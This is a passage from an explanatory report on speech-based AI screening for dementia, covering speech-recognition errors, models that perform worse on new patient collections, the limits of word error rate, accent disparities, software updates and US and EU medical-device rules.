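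Specificity can fall for a similar reason. Benchmark controls are mostly healthy volunteers, but clinics also see people whose thinking or speech is affected by something other than dementia. The Alzheimer's Association advises against cognitive testing during delirium, a major depressive episode or severe lack of sleep, or soon after a patient starts taking sedatives. A doctor can ask about these before a test, but someone recording alone at home may not know they matter.

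Old benchmark recordings can also make ASR look worse than it would be in a clinic, because it makes more errors on poor audio. A clinic could therefore lose less accuracy to ASR errors than the ADReSS studies suggest and still have a less accurate test overall.

### A model that met the limits until it met new patients

Madden and colleagues tested both problems at once, using Whisper transcripts throughout. They split 549 Cookie Theft recordings from the Pitt corpus into three parts, with no speaker in more than one. Their best model combined word weights like Samanta's with a vector representing the meaning of the whole text. On the 97 test recordings, its sensitivity was 93% and its accuracy 92%, which implies a specificity of about 91%. At the Alzheimer's Association panel's assumed prevalence, it would miss three of every 100 people screened and wrongly flag six, well within the panel's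 limits.

The researchers then tested the model on the Lu corpus, a separate collection with 16 people with Alzheimer's disease and 27 controls. It flagged only seven of the 16 patients. Specificity was 86%, and the AUC was 0.64. At the same prevalence, the model would miss 19 people per 100 screened.

The fall was probably smaller than it looks, because the first result seems to have been high by chance. On the third part of the Pitt corpus, a development set of 115 recordings, accuracy was 79%. Combining this with the first result gives 85%, so a fall from 85% to 70% is a better estimate than one from 92%. The 95% confidence interval for the new sensitivity is also wide, from about 23% to 67%, because there were only 16 patients, but even 67% is too low for screening.

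Lowering the threshold would not make the model accurate enough. At a sensitivity of 85%, only 39% of the people it flagged had Alzheimer's disease, compared with 37% if it had flagged everyone, since 16 of the 43 people were patients. By these figures, the model would correctly clear about six of the 27 controls.

It is unclear how much of the fall came from speech recognition. Madden and colleagues transcribed 20 recordings from each group by hand and found no significant difference in WER between patients and controls. They didn't run the classifier on manual transcripts or compare WER between the two collections. The speakers in the new collection were also older, with an average age of 79 compared with 68.

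A further test included people with other kinds of dementia, whom a memory clinic would also see. The paper reports a sensitivity of 57%, a specificity of 76% and a precision of 50% for what it describes as a comparison of dementia with controls. With 27 people in each group, however, those rates would give a precision of about 70%. The reported figures fit groups of 16 and 38, as if patients with other dementias had been counted as controls, so they don't measure how well the model detects those diseases.

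Other systems have also done worse on new recordings. Wang and colleagues' sound-and-text classifier had an AUC 0.107 lower on ADReSS when they trained it on a different collection. Fristed and colleagues haven't yet shown how well their system would do when trained on a different collection. For every possible pair of participants, they trained the system on everyone else and tested it on that pair, so the training data always included people from the same country and, in most cases, the same research site. They could run a harder test with the data they already have by training on the British participants and testing on the American ones.

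### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppliers can quote a WER more easily than a sensitivity, but it is weak evidence that a transcript is safe to use. The clinicians in Ellis and colleagues' study rated the clinical impact of each error as none, minimal or significant. The researchers then compared these ratings with WER, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

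Tau for WER was 0.21. If no pairs were tied, the utterance with the higher WER would also have the more serious error in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The best of the 28 automatic measures, a language model that checks whether each version implies the other, had an absolute tau of 0.42.

Two examples show why WER did so poorly. When a doctor asked about swelling of the lips and throat, a patient answered "Not throat", and the recogniser wrote "not so". The WER was only 12%, but the clinicians rated the impact as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a dangerous symptom. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". The WER was 33%, but the clinicians saw no impact.

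The study probably understates how useful WER is in ordinary practice. Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts, which have a WER of zero and no clinical impact, and added utterances with many errors. The two clinicians initially agreed on only 79% of ratings, so no measure could have matched both of them perfectly. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, which sells an automated system for talking to patients.

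Ellis and colleagues' language-model judge would not suit dementia screening either, because its instructions treat missing fillers as cosmetic errors. A clinic should instead ask a supplier how many patients and how many healthy people get a different label when a person corrects the transcript. In Kang and colleagues' test, eight of 48 labels changed overall, which a clinic could not tell from the 34% WER or the unchanged accuracy.

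### Accents and languages

Even if the average loss is acceptable, the loss could be much larger for some groups. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) found that five commercial recognisers had an average WER of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Those recognisers are now old, and the gap may have narrowed. But if it persists in a dementia test, transcripts of healthy Black speakers could be missing more of the words that make a description look healthy, so these speakers could receive more false alarms.

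No study described here measured the loss of diagnostic accuracy separately by accent, dialect or ethnic group. The story-recall study couldn't have done so, because 193 of its 200 participants were white and four were Black. Even if all four had been impaired and the system had detected every one, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity among Black participants would run from 40% to 100%. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within ten points takes about 60 impaired people in each group.

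The participants also had to speak English as a first language and have access to a smartphone they could use. Fristed and colleagues suggest that their results hold across British and American accents, but these rules excluded many people whose speech a recogniser might transcribe less accurately. A clinic that serves such patients would need results from them, based on both automatic and manual transcripts. Without the manual transcripts, it couldn't tell whether a higher false alarm rate came from the recogniser or from a classifier fitted to a particular way of speaking.

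Other languages need their own tests because both the recogniser and the signs of impairment can differ between languages. Madden and colleagues note that recordings from people who don't speak English are still scarce in DementiaBank, the archive that holds the Pitt corpus.

### When the recogniser changes

A clinic may end up using a different version of a system from the one it approved. If the recogniser runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can update it without changing the classifier. Even an update that lowers the WER can make results worse, as Xu and colleagues suspected with their pronoun ratings, because the classifier learned from transcripts with the old errors.

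Updates matter most for people who take the test more than once. When a result suggests possible impairment, the Alzheimer's Association guide proposes further evaluation or another test after six months or at the next annual visit. Suppose a person says "um" ten times at both tests. Medium Whisper kept 4% of fillers before Akinrintoyo and colleagues retrained it and 70% afterwards. If a clinic switched to the retrained model between the tests, the count would rise from zero or one to about seven, and the person would seem more hesitant even though their speech hadn't changed.

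If the clinic kept the original audio, with the patient's consent, it could run both recordings through the same version of the software. It could also control when to update by running the software itself. Madden and colleagues chose an open program for summarising transcripts partly because suppliers regularly update closed models, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Before accepting an update, a clinic can run a fixed set of stored recordings through both versions and count the labels that change. If none of n recordings changes, the true rate of change is probably below:

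upper limit ≈ 3 / n

If an update changes none of the results on 100 recordings, the clinic can rule out a change rate above about 3%. With 300 recordings, it can rule out a rate above about 1%. The clinic should count changes separately for patients and healthy people, because an update that flags more of both can leave overall accuracy the same.

### What regulators require

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose a disease is generally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category for computerised cognitive assessment aids, which estimate a person's level of cognitive function. By definition, these aids don't identify whether someone has a particular diagnosis, so a speech test that labels people as likely to have Alzheimer's disease would fall outside the category.

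US law also allows a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes, including how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A clinic should ask whether such a plan covers the recogniser as well as the classifier, especially if another company supplies the recogniser.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions usually needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in such devices as high-risk. The Act requires suitable and representative data, automatic logs, human oversight and a statement of the system's accuracy. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

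None of these laws sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum WER for dementia screening. A manufacturer must support its claims about its product, but the clinic still has to decide how many missed cases and false alarms it can accept.
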